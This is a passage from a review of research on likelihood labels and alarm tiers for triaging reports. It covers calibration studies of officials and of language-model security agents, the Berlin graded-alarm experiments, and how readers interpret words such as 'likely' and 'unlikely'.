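People who assess uncertain claims for a living are not obviously better at this. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 judgements made by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. A typical question asked for the chance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that participants thought 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. Two thirds of participants would have got a better Brier score by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

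Respondents had some ability to sort true statements from false ones, since statements they rated 10 per cent likely were true only 32 per cent of the time. They had almost no such ability at the top of the scale, where statements rated at 80, 90 and 95 per cent were true 55, 57 and 62 per cent of the time. A queue with a separate tier for each of those ratings would be little better than one that grouped them together. Respondents were also overconfident in a part of the survey that used the American intelligence terms instead of numbers. Friedman found that "almost certain" statements were true 68 per cent of the time and those with a "remote chance" 12 per cent.

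The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they saw. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. An analyst who grades machine reports by asking "is this true?" may well have the same bias.

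Friedman also gave some officials a two-minute text about the overconfidence of earlier groups. It improved their average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274, almost entirely by making them less certain, so it probably improved their calibration more than their ability to tell true statements from false ones. All these results come from quick survey answers, not finished intelligence. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were not confident enough.

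### Repeated answers and second reviewers

If a model's first answer is unreliable, asking again may not help much. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 security alerts from a recorded network, 225 of which came from an attack. The model could search the network's logs before passing each alert to an analyst or closing it. A single quick investigation missed 40 per cent of the attack alerts, while a majority vote across three independent investigations missed 54 per cent. The vote treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous result, a difference that a label based on agreement would keep.

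Having the model review its own work was worse. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Under the first method, the model made most of its changes without any new evidence.

Separate reviewing models have a better record, though the tests are small. In *RuleForge*, the reviewing model's reasoning matched that of human experts on six of nine detection rules, and it was too confident about the other three. Sava and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, review the 44 programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled "suspicious". This cut the "suspicious" tier to 35 programs and raised its share of malware from 84 to 94 per cent, but the second model cleared two pieces of malware that an analyst would otherwise have seen.

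### Agents told to tie confidence to evidence

Tsegai and colleagues traced many of the missed attacks to empty searches. Their five ordinary methods closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18 per cent) came from the attack. That is the same share as in the whole sample, so closing an alert after an empty search was no better than closing one at random.

The researchers then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. Another sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and rates how strongly it can challenge the verdict. A third makes the final decision or sends the case back for more evidence. Its instructions reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports, and set 0.5 to 0.7 where the evidence is thin. They also state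 that a search that finds nothing is not enough to close an alert.

AIDA forwarded 230 alerts, of which 218 came from the attack, and closed 1,017, of which seven did. If these groups are treated as two tiers, 95 per cent of the alerts in the upper tier and 0.7 per cent in the lower were true, a far better separation than any of the ordinary methods achieved. However, the sample was easy to sort in hindsight, because two web-server rules had raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. An analyst who knew this could have done better than AIDA by sorting the alerts by rule. AIDA also missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from the two main kinds of web scanning. One of those four recorded the attacker gaining extra rights on a machine, which is more serious than a scan.

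These results concern the decisions, and the researchers did not report whether verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 were right more often than those with 0.6. It is therefore unclear whether the instructions made the numbers informative. In one case they describe, the first agent gave a confidence of 0.95 to its verdict that a series of ordinary email logins was an attack, and the final agent overruled it.

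An analyst who used the strength of the challenge to decide which of AIDA's verdicts to check would have had no warning of any of its 19 remaining errors. The strength was 0.8 or more in all 31 cases where the final agent overruled the first, each time correctly, and 0.2 or less in the other 1,216 cases, which included all 19 errors.

### Tiers based on corroboration

A rule can also assign tiers without using a model's assessment. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs suspicious programs on an isolated computer, or sandbox, and records what they do. The system gives each item of evidence, such as a file's digital fingerprint or a network address, one of three statuses. An item is "corroborated" if at least one source besides the sandbox has reported it. An item found only by the sandbox is "attested" if it is a type of behaviour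 or something the sandbox recorded directly, and "observed" if it is a lone address or similar detail. Only corroborated items qualify for automatic action, such as blocking an address.

In a test with 35 malware samples, only 48 of 489 items qualified for a machine to act on unsupervised. The test can't show whether the tiers separate true from false, because Kekatos and colleagues did not count how many of the 48 or the other 441 were harmful. They say they do not regard the 441 as false alarms. Of the 48, 34 were fingerprints that matched entries in MalwareBazaar, the public database from which the researchers had taken the samples, so a match was almost guaranteed. Only the other 14, network items that also appeared in a separate list of attackers' infrastructure, had independent support. The system also never blocked anything, though doing so might have exposed mistakes.

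The status is a confidence label, not a plausibility label, and the two can differ. One sample was a password-stealing program whose fingerprint became "corroborated" because the database already listed it. Network addresses that appeared only in the sandbox stayed at "observed", the lowest status. A server that an attacker set up yesterday will seldom be on any list, so such a rule tends to place the newest threats at the bottom. It would also place a harmless address at the top if somebody had wrongly added it to a public list.

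The system also uses a language model to summarise the evidence, and checks whether each statement cites an item that exists. Of 437 statements, 121 passed. The system marked 263 as "unsupported" because they cited nothing, and deleted 53 because they cited items that did not exist. A reader could sensibly start with the 121, though some may cite real items that do not support them, since the system checks only that the cited item exists.

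### When the mix of cases changes

The shares above apply only to the samples that produced them. If one program in 100 were malware instead of one in two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors at the same rates, its "malicious" tier would be 14 per cent malware instead of 94, and its "suspicious" tier 5 per cent instead of 84. For this reason, Sava and colleagues warn against reading their figures as forecasts for real queues. AIDA raised few false alarms, so the share of true alerts among those it passed on would fall less, from 95 per cent to about 45 per cent if one alert in 100 came from an attack. On a second recorded network, where 6 per cent of 337 alerts came from an attack, it caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

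Elkan's formula can correct percentages for a new base rate, but only if the error rates stay the same. They often don't, because the cases become harder or easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 78 per cent of the malware "malicious" in the smallest fifth of programs, but only 33 per cent in the largest fifth. Google's open model Gemma 4 26B raised more false alarms on larger programs, labelling 27 per cent of the harmless programs malicious in the smallest fifth and 83 per cent in the largest. If a company started to receive larger files, its tiers would change even if the model stayed the same.

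Mixing easy and hard cases in one queue can also put reports in the wrong order. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A hard report marked 80 per cent is then less likely to be true than an easy one marked 75, yet it comes first in the queue. Recalibrating the whole queue with a single curve would change both percentages but not their order. Fixing the order requires a separate correction for each type of case, and therefore enough checked reports of each type. These must include reports from the bottom tier, which analysts short of time would otherwise never open.

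## Laboratory experiments with graded alarms

Accurate tiers don't help if people respond to all of them in the same way. To find out whether they do, experimenters give people the same detector with different displays and count the responses. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in 1988 and tested it on only four people, who handled alerts while keeping a moving cursor on target. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), report that graded alerts helped the four deal with alerts when the cursor was hard to control, but did not help them control it. Later experiments used larger groups, and the most detailed were done at the Technische Universität Berlin.

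### The Berlin simulation

The chemical plant in the earlier sections is a computer simulation that gives each participant two jobs at once. In the ordering task, the participant has 15 seconds to subtract one three-digit number from another and send the result as an order for chemicals. In the alert task, about six containers a minute pass a control station. For each one, a detector shows a coloured light and a message, such as that the molecular weight of the contents is "potentially too high". The participant has about five seconds to click "repair" or let the container pass. In some versions, the participant cannot find out anything else about the container.

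A correct order earns 1.5 points and a wrong decision about a container loses two. Each point is worth about two euro cents, so attention to one task costs money in the other. Before the test, participants practise on a series of containers and hear a sound after every wrong decision. In the comparison of three displays described above, the researchers also told participants exactly what share of the alarms in each colour were true. The experiments therefore show how people use labels they already understand.

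### Where the cry-wolf effect goes

In an earlier experiment summarised by Wiczorek and colleagues, Wiczorek and Manzey compared a single red alarm with a two-tier version of the same detector. The single alarm was true 43 per cent of the time, and people responded to only about 70 per cent of its alerts, a typical cry-wolf effect. With two tiers, 88 per cent of the red alarms were true and people responded to 99 per cent of them, while 29 per cent of the lower-tier warnings were true and people responded to 31 per cent of them.

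Because warnings were much more common than red alarms, people with tiered alarms responded to only 47 per cent of all alerts. They ignored more alerts than people with the single alarm did, but most of those were alerts they were right to ignore. The cry-wolf effect remained, but it had shifted to the lower tier.

Participants knew only each container's colour, so the response rates imply roughly how many faulty ones they repaired. Out of 100 containers, the estimate is about 20 with the single alarm and 18 or 19 with two tiers. The two tiers cut needless repairs from about 27 to 13 but probably did not help people catch more faults.

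Participants also trusted the two-tier system more and completed more orders with it. They may have trusted it more because a warning meant only that the weight was "possibly too high", so a sound container did not prove the warning wrong.

### Probability matching and extreme responding

People responded to warnings almost exactly as often as the warnings were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The main alternative is extreme responding, in which a person responds to nearly all alerts of one kind or to nearly none. The Berlin researchers set the cutoffs at 90 and 10 per cent.

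Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true lowers accuracy if nothing distinguishes one alarm from the next. Suppose 70 of 100 alarms are true. A person who responds to all of them is right 70 times. A person who responds to a random 70 is right only 58 times on average, by answering 49 true alarms and ignoring nine false ones.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments. In the first, 56 students worked with single alarms that were true 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. By the second half of the test, students in the 10 per cent group responded to about 16 per cent of alarms, and those in the 70 and 90 per cent groups responded to almost all of them.

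For the less reliable alarms, the group averages looked like probability matching, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, three responded to practically all of them, and the other 16 responded to some and ignored others. This last group tended to respond more often than matching would predict. When half of the alarms were true, for example, they responded to 66 per cent.

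An average response rate can hide a split between people who respond to every alarm in a tier and people who respond to none. If analysts read reports the same way, a tier from which they read a few reports on average may go completely unread on some shifts.

The experiment penalized misses and false alarms equally, so ignoring alarms that were mostly false led to the fewest errors and left more time for orders. Manzey and colleagues conclude that operators should be required to respond to every alarm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and nobody can check the alarm. Cockpit systems that warn of an imminent collision already come with this requirement.

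### Adding a third tier

If people respond to every alarm in a tier that is mostly true, but match their response rate to the share of true alarms in the lower tier, splitting the lower tier might improve their choices. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this by dividing 44 students among displays with one signal, two tiers and three tiers. They call these two-, three- and four-stage systems because they also count the green light for sound containers as a stage.

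The table gives the average responses. The last two columns follow from these averages, assuming people could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour.

| Display | Alerts answered | Faulty containers ignored | Sound containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 38 of 68 red | 13 | 22 |
| Two tiers | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 12 | 11 |
| Three tiers | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 9 |

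Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two tiers than with one signal, and fewer still with three. The researchers attribute the improvement to fewer needless repairs, because they found no significant difference in misses. That is a serious limitation, since a miss is usually the more dangerous error. Three tiers may still have reduced misses, because the average was lower and an experiment with about 15 people per display could easily fail to detect a difference of that size.

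Before rounding, the last two columns add up to about 35, 22 and 18 wrong decisions for one, two and three tiers, compared with lowest possible totals of 29, 17 and 17. Most of the gain from the second tier therefore came from the extra information. The third tier helped by changing which containers students habitually repaired. Students with two tiers repaired 12 yellow containers, most of which were sound, while students with three tiers repaired 12 amber ones, about half of which were faulty.

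This time, the tiers did not improve performance on the ordering task. People with the single alarm responded to 56 per cent of alerts, compared with about 70 per cent in the earlier experiment, where the tiers did help, so there was less time for the tiers to save.

There is little evidence on longer scales. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) discusses two older studies. In 1991, Shurtleff had people identify shapes as friend or foe with the help of alarms that had four, six or eight stages. The four-stage and eight-stage versions beat an on-off alarm, but none of the three graded versions beat another. In 2002, St. John and Manes found that six stages were better than an on-off alarm in a visual search task, but they did not test a shorter graded scale.

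### One stricter alarm instead

The students with three tiers responded to all the red alerts, most of the amber and almost none of the yellow. They may have treated the scale as an ordinary two-state alarm, reading red and amber as "repair" and yellow and green as "leave it". If so, a designer could get the same result from a single red light with a stricter threshold.

Zirk and colleagues tested this with 60 students and four displays. Three were the same as before. The fourth had a stricter alarm, with a single red signal for the containers that would otherwise be red or amber, so that 69 per cent of its alarms were true instead of 43 per cent. Students who used it missed significantly fewer faulty containers than any other group, although the stricter detector misses about seven faulty containers in 100 and the others miss only about one.

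The reason is that people followed the stricter alarm. The students who had it all missed the same number of faulty containers and made the same number of needless repairs, which suggests that they repaired every container it flagged and no others. The other displays flagged more of the faulty containers, but people ignored many of those alerts.

The combined d′ of person and detector was highest with the stricter alarm, significantly above all three other displays. Three tiers did significantly better than the ordinary single alarm, but two tiers did not. The 14 students with three tiers only partly reduced them to a choice between answering and ignoring. Ten ignored at least nine in ten yellow alerts, and seven answered at least nine in ten amber ones. The other seven answered some amber alerts and ignored others.

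A single well-placed boundary was thus the best display when people only had to choose between repairing and ignoring. Deciding what to read first involves more choices. An analyst with time for only 16 reports benefits from knowing which of 34 are red, and one who finishes all 34 benefits from knowing which of the remaining reports to open next. A stricter alarm provides neither. Zirk and colleagues also doubt that developers, who could be held liable for missed events, would accept an alarm that misses more of them. They suggest three tiers as a compromise.

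### Pilots and baggage screeners

Graded alarms have done worse in some other laboratory studies. Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, who used a joystick for a task like flight control while watching a small display of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would come too close. An alert warned of predicted conflicts, using either a single signal or a version that added a "maybe" level, and every pilot used both versions.

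Overall, the extra level made the pilots neither faster nor more accurate. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7 per cent higher with the extra level. In the second, when the joystick task was difficult, they were worse at picking out conflicts if they had the graded alert. Sorkin's participants had benefited from graded alerts in that condition.

The design may explain part of this, because the levels added little information. In the published counts for the second experiment, 72 per cent of the plain alerts were true, compared with 71 per cent of the top-level alerts and 50 per cent of the "maybe" alerts. In Berlin, 43 per cent of the single alarms were true, but after the alarm was split into levels, 88 per cent of those in the top level were. The "maybe" level also marked aircraft that would pass close to the permitted distance, so it reflected how near an aircraft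 would come as much as how likely a conflict was.

Wickens and Colcombe also found that pilots did better after the alert threshold was lowered, whereas the Berlin students did better with a stricter one. These results can be reconciled by looking at how often the alerts were true. About 70 per cent of the pilots' alerts were still true at the lower threshold, and Manzey and colleagues found that most people respond to nearly every alarm at that level. The ordinary Berlin alarm was true less than half the time, and many people stop responding to alarms that are so often false. However, Colcombe found in four experiments with a similar cockpit display that more false alarms made pilots perform worse on their other tasks, and that graded alerts did not make up for this.

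A newer test, reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), gave 18 students nine seconds to search each X-ray image of baggage for knives, guns and similar objects. Thirty per cent of the images contained one. A simulated AI system labelled each image either "danger" or "safe", or used a graded version that added "warning" and "possible safe". The system was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, with six students at each level.

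At 70 and 80 per cent, the two versions did not differ significantly. At 90 per cent, the graded labels were clearly worse. Students using them had an average d′ of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone, so they would have done better by always following it. With the two plain labels, students did about 11 per cent better than the system alone. It is hard to see how the extra labels lowered performance so much, since only 16 of every 100 images carried one at that level. With six people in the group, one or two poor performers could account for much of the drop.

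### When people can check

The pilots, the baggage screeners and many of the Berlin participants could look at the evidence themselves. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, half of the 60 participants had a "check" button that opened a picture of the container, which showed conclusively whether it was faulty.

People with the single alarm checked 92 per cent of alerts and repaired only 1 per cent without looking. People with two tiers also checked 92 per cent of the warnings, but they checked only 37 per cent of the red alarms and repaired the rest without looking. In a block of 100 containers, the tiers saved about nine checks out of 63. Both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the group with tiers completed more orders.

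When people had a reliable way to check alerts, the tiers saved time but did not improve accuracy. People acted on the near-certain alerts and checked the doubtful ones, roughly in line with the value of the information a check would provide. They checked top-tier alerts least often, whereas a queue sorted by likelihood encourages people to look at those alerts first.

Letting people check alarms can nearly eliminate the cry-wolf effect, even without tiers. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could check any alarm in about eight seconds. Even when only 10 per cent of alarms were true, checking was the most common response, and no student ignored more than 90 per cent of the alarms. At that rate, students made the right decision on 98 per cent of alarms, compared with 87 per cent when 90 per cent of alarms were true and many students responded without checking.

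The checks took time. Students in the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks. The two experiments had different participants, but the gap is large.

In the third experiment, each check took longer, about 14 seconds, but students checked only slightly less often. A heavier workload had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, students had to exchange coolant in the plant as well as place orders and handle alarms. They now ignored most alarms when 10 per cent were true, and responded to most without checking when 70 per cent were true. At 30 per cent, checking was still the most common response.

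The students were also more willing to risk a needless repair than a miss. When 90 per cent of alarms were true, they often made the repair without checking, accepting a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. They usually checked when only 10 per cent were true, although ignoring an alarm then carried the same chance of error and the same penalty. Similar caution could lead analysts to spend time on unlikely reports that a strict ranking would leave until last.

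Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), found similar caution in 72 students who searched blurred pictures for the digit 3. A program indicated whether the digit was there, and students could give up two points for a second look. They took second looks more often when the program had found nothing, even when its positive and negative results were both right 80 per cent of the time. Describing the task as cancer screening instead of tissue sorting also increased second looks, mainly among students whose program was prone to false alarms. Readers may therefore give a lower tier more attention if they believe that missing something in it would be serious.

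All these checks were quick, and most gave a perfect answer. In a 2008 experiment by Bustamante, extra gauge readings still left at least a 12 per cent chance of error, and graded alarms did not help the people who had them. Reading a machine's report may be more like Bustamante's task, particularly if the report cites evidence the reader can't verify.

### From containers to written reports

The base rate of faults is probably the biggest obstacle to applying these results to real queues. The Berlin researchers made 30 per cent of containers faulty so that enough faults would occur in a session of about 20 minutes. At that rate, people answered nearly all the red alerts. If only one container in 100 were faulty, about 14 per cent of red alerts would be true, and Manzey and colleagues found that people who could not check ignored most alarms that were right roughly that often. A red label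 alone won't keep people reading, because they respond to how often that tier has been right.

Another large difference is that participants could repair a container with one click, while reading a report takes minutes. Containers in the Berlin simulation also arrived one at a time and disappeared within seconds, so nobody had to choose which of several waiting alerts to open first. The simulation tests whether labels affect how people divide their effort between alerts and other work, and only indirectly tests whether labels lead to a better reading order.

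The search task by St. John and Manes comes closer. People saw many marked locations and could see any of them more clearly by holding the mouse over it for one second. The six-stage markings improved their search, but people had no second task to do at the same time.

A report also contains evidence besides its label. The Berlin students without a check button could not tell two yellow alerts apart, so the colour was their best guide. An analyst may recognise a harmless printer in the first line of an unlikely-looking report and close it, or see that a "likely" report rests on a misread log. This evidence could make labels less valuable than they were in Berlin, as the results for pilots and baggage screeners tentatively suggest. It could also let a skilled reader correct some of the machine's errors, which no participant could do from a coloured light.

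Most of the participants were students, and the pilots were still in training. Experienced analysts know more about their subject and have stronger habits, and missing a report has worse consequences for them than losing a few cents. They also work with the same labels for months, so the cry-wolf effect has more time to develop. It is unclear whether they would follow tiers more or less closely than the students did.

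The students had an advantage over analysts because they practised with feedback on every error, including faulty containers they had let pass. An analyst who leaves the bottom tier unread gets no such feedback and may never find out how many of its reports were true. In many queues, a tier's name is the only guide to its reliability, so each reader has to guess what percentage a word such as "likely" stands for.

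## Experiments on how people read likelihood words

People's readings of likelihood words vary widely, even among specialists. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, could replace phrases from official scales. The best fit for "likely" averaged 69 per cent, with a standard deviation of 25 points, so one analyst could easily take another's "likely" to mean an even chance. "Remote chance" averaged 23 per cent, slightly higher than "very unlikely", although the American scale puts "remote" at 1 to 5 per cent. A few very high answers, perhaps from analysts who misread the task, probably raised that average.

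On average, people took both "very likely" and "almost certainly" to mean a probability of about 83 per cent. If a queue's top two tiers had those names, readers would have to tell them apart by their position on the screen.

### A table, a pop-up note or a range beside the word

Organisations usually deal with this variation by publishing a table that gives a range for each word. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the American table on 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian. The volunteers read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the figure the writer had in mind. Some saw only the words. Others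 could click on a link to the official table or hover over the word to see its range. The rest saw the range in brackets after the word.

Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span the two ranges covered. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent and the official range was 5 to 20 per cent, the ranges shared 10 of 19 points, which gave a score of 53 per cent.

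Readers can score lower on this measure for being more precise. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75 per cent scores only 60 per cent, even though that range is within the official 55 to 80. Mandel and Irwin (2021) therefore re-analysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, calculating instead what share of the reader's range lay inside the official one. They also dropped 190 answers in which the lowest figure was above the highest. Wintle and colleagues had rearranged the figures in those answers.

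| Format | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, re-analysis | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up note | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range beside word | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The scores rose under the fairer measure, but the formats ranked in the same order. A table one click away helped a little, and a range beside the word helped much more.

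One reason is that people rarely looked at the table. Only 47 per cent of those with the link opened it, and on average they did so for two of the eight sentences. The pop-up note did little better, although the instructions pointed it out. The printed range also had an advantage in this kind of test, because people had to say what the writers meant and the answer was next to the word. Even so, 18 per cent of best estimates fell outside the range.

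Readers disagreed more about the negative terms than the positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for triage because the lower tiers usually hold most of the reports, and readers have to decide whether to leave them unread.

David Budescu and colleagues had already found a similar pattern with the IPCC's scale. In one of their experiments, described by Wintle and colleagues, 21 per cent of best estimates fell inside the official range when people saw only the words, 19 per cent when they also had the table, and 30 per cent when the sentence included the range. In another, people clicked the link to the table only one time in eight. Budescu's group also ran the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages, and printing the range in the sentence again worked better.

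Agreement was much lower than for the American scale, probably in part because the IPCC's ranges overlap. Readers' interpretations also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change.

### Words, numbers or both

People may misread a likelihood word even after seeing a table that defines it. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a fictional intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Everyone first saw NATO's scale of likelihood words, though some saw it without the percentages. The forecast was that half of the civilians would survive or, in another version, die. It gave the likelihood as a word, a word followed by its percentage range, or the range alone.

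People who read only the word gave a median best estimate of about 50 per cent for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had just seen the scale. People who read a range, with or without the word, clearly separated high likelihoods from low ones. The range alone worked as well as the range and word together.

Just over half of the participants who had the full scale looked at it again before answering. Among those who saw only the word, looking again improved agreement with the scale, but they still agreed with it less than people who saw the range in the sentence. Printing the range there saves readers from having to find the table, remember the range and set aside the meaning they already gave the word.

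The medians of 50 per cent probably make the problem look worse than it is. Among people who saw only the word, 11 per cent answered 50 per cent and gave no range around it, compared with 0.3 per cent in each of the other formats. Mandel and Irwin suggest that such people can't translate likelihood words into numbers, but the forecast was about "half of these civilians", so some may have repeated the only proportion in the sentence. When the researchers left out everyone who answered 50 per cent, the medians for both words fell within NATO's ranges.

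A reader may also mistake a printed range, as in "likely (60–90%)", for the margin of error in that particular report, when it is only the definition of the word. Mandel and Irwin would rather replace the words with a figure or range specific to each case. Both approaches need accurate numbers. In the insurance company's larger queue, only 17.5 per cent of the reports marked "likely" were true, so printing the official range beside the word would have made the label more misleading.

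### Scales built from readers' own usage

Another approach is to fit the scale to what readers already think the words mean. Ho and colleagues used their Canadian analysts' ratings to draw a curve for each phrase, showing how well each probability fitted the phrase. They put the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed. They then tested the scale on 27 British analysts, whose readings fell inside the new ranges 79 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 56 per cent for the scale that British Defence Intelligence then used and 53 per cent for the American one.

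They also built a climate scale from the answers of about 340 Americans. In Britain, 50 per cent of participants' best estimates fell inside its ranges, compared with 27 per cent for the IPCC's ranges, even though participants had the IPCC's table in front of them. Results in Australia were similar.

The improvement had drawbacks. On the new climate scale, "likely" runs from 40 to 75 per cent, so it covers some events that are more likely not to happen. "Very likely" starts at 75 per cent instead of 90, and a wider range captures more answers regardless of how well readers understand the term. Such a scale should reduce misunderstandings about percentages, but it would not change the order of reports in a queue.

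### Advice inside the word

Likelihood words can also suggest what to do. "Unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that an event won't happen, and "some chance" to the possibility that it will. Psychologists call this directionality. Wintle and colleagues mention an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had given the two phrases the same probability.

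Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, studied the effect in two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said either that it was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in the second experiment). In the story, they followed the forecast and did not invest, then learned what the stock had done.

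When the forecast gave the stock a low chance of rising, participants found an adviser who had used a number more credible than one who had said "unlikely" if the stock then rose, and less credible if it fell. The format made no difference when the forecast was that the stock would probably rise. Collins and Mandel attribute this to "unlikely" sounding like advice not to buy, which brought the adviser more blame or credit for the result. In the second experiment, participants also said that "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that the low number conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation.

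The word "unlikely" on the payroll report may therefore discourage an analyst from opening it, while "30% chance" might encourage them to. A designer might change how many people open the reports in a tier just by renaming the tier. The wording could also affect trust over time. Three of the ten reports in the "unlikely" tier are true, as expected at 30 per cent, but an analyst who skipped one of them may think the label was bad advice.

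### When one event produces several reports

Likelihood words are also hard to combine. Suppose the insurance company's program writes two reports about the payroll database, one based on a server log and one on a network sensor, and marks both "unlikely", at 30 per cent. The base rate is 10 per cent, so each report multiplies the odds by almost four. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance that somebody is copying the database is about 62 per cent, which makes it "likely". A reader who has only the words may think that two doubtful reports are no better than one.

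A conclusion that depends on two "likely" claims can also be less likely than either of them. If there is a 70 per cent chance that an intruder stole a password, and a 70 per cent chance that they used it if they stole it, the chance that they did both is only 49 per cent.

Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, had people average and multiply probabilities. Their answers were less accurate and less coherent when the probabilities were given as words instead of numbers. People who were good with numbers did better with numerical probabilities but not with verbal ones. Participants also translated the same words into different numbers within a short session. A program that can recognise related reports could avoid the problem by doing the calculation itself and putting one label on the event.

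### From reading to choosing

Participants in these experiments and in the studies of choices below judged one forecast or made one decision at a time, so none of this research tested whether labels help people put a queue in order. The studies of choices do show whether the form of a label affects how people act.

Some intelligence organisations avoid stating likelihoods as numbers because they fear that a precise figure looks more rigorous than it is and makes leaders too willing to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. The working-paper version, *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, covers 407 officials and 3,017 people recruited online.

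The fear proved wrong for people who received assessments. Officials who read numbers were less willing to support risky action than those who read words, and more open to gathering further information. But participants who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers. The first result is mildly encouraging for triage, since opening a report is a way of gathering information. However, the officials were considering proposals for action, not choosing which reports to read.

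Weather experiments come closer to repeated work with labels. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, used a game about salting roads, which LeClerc (2014) describes in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. In one experiment, 304 people recruited from psychology courses each managed a town's roads for 120 imaginary winter days. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeded one in six. Participants could win a few real dollars by managing their budget well.

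Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of frost, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Others had a decision aid that recommended salting whenever the chance was 17 per cent or more. The table covers people who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. Its last two columns cover only nights when the chance of frost was close to 17 per cent.

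| Added to the temperature | Average daily loss beyond the best policy | Salted at 10–16% chance | Did not salt at 17–23% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| "20% chance" | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 21% | 54% |

People made significantly better decisions when they saw the chance in either form than when they saw only the temperature, and they also trusted the forecasts more. The advice did not help significantly. Always following it would have matched the best policy, but people ignored about half of its recommendations to salt when the chance was just above the threshold. In a related experiment, making the advice slightly less prone to false alarms had no significant effect on compliance or decision quality, while adding a probability improved both.

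Near the threshold, however, the percentages made people less cautious. They salted less often both when it was needless and when it was worthwhile. Many of them seem to have thought a 20 per cent chance was low enough to ignore, although the possible loss was six times the cost of salt. Analysts could make the same mistake with the payroll report if its label gave the likelihood but not the severity.

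The accuracy of the first forecasts people saw also mattered. In the less accurate set, forecasts missed the actual temperature by an average of 6.5 degrees Fahrenheit, compared with 3.3 in the other. When people began with the less accurate set, the format made no significant difference to their decisions, even after the forecasts improved. If the first labels in a report queue are poor, readers might similarly be slow to trust later ones, even if they are better.

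The experiment compared a numerical likelihood with no likelihood, so it can't show that numbers work better than words. The people who saw no likelihood had only a temperature to go on, whereas a written report describes what happened.

Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009), in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers*, studied forecasts that combined a stated likelihood with a supporting story. People who were good with numbers relied more on the likelihood, while those who were less good relied more on the story. Dieckmann's doctoral dissertation reports the same pattern with intelligence forecasts.

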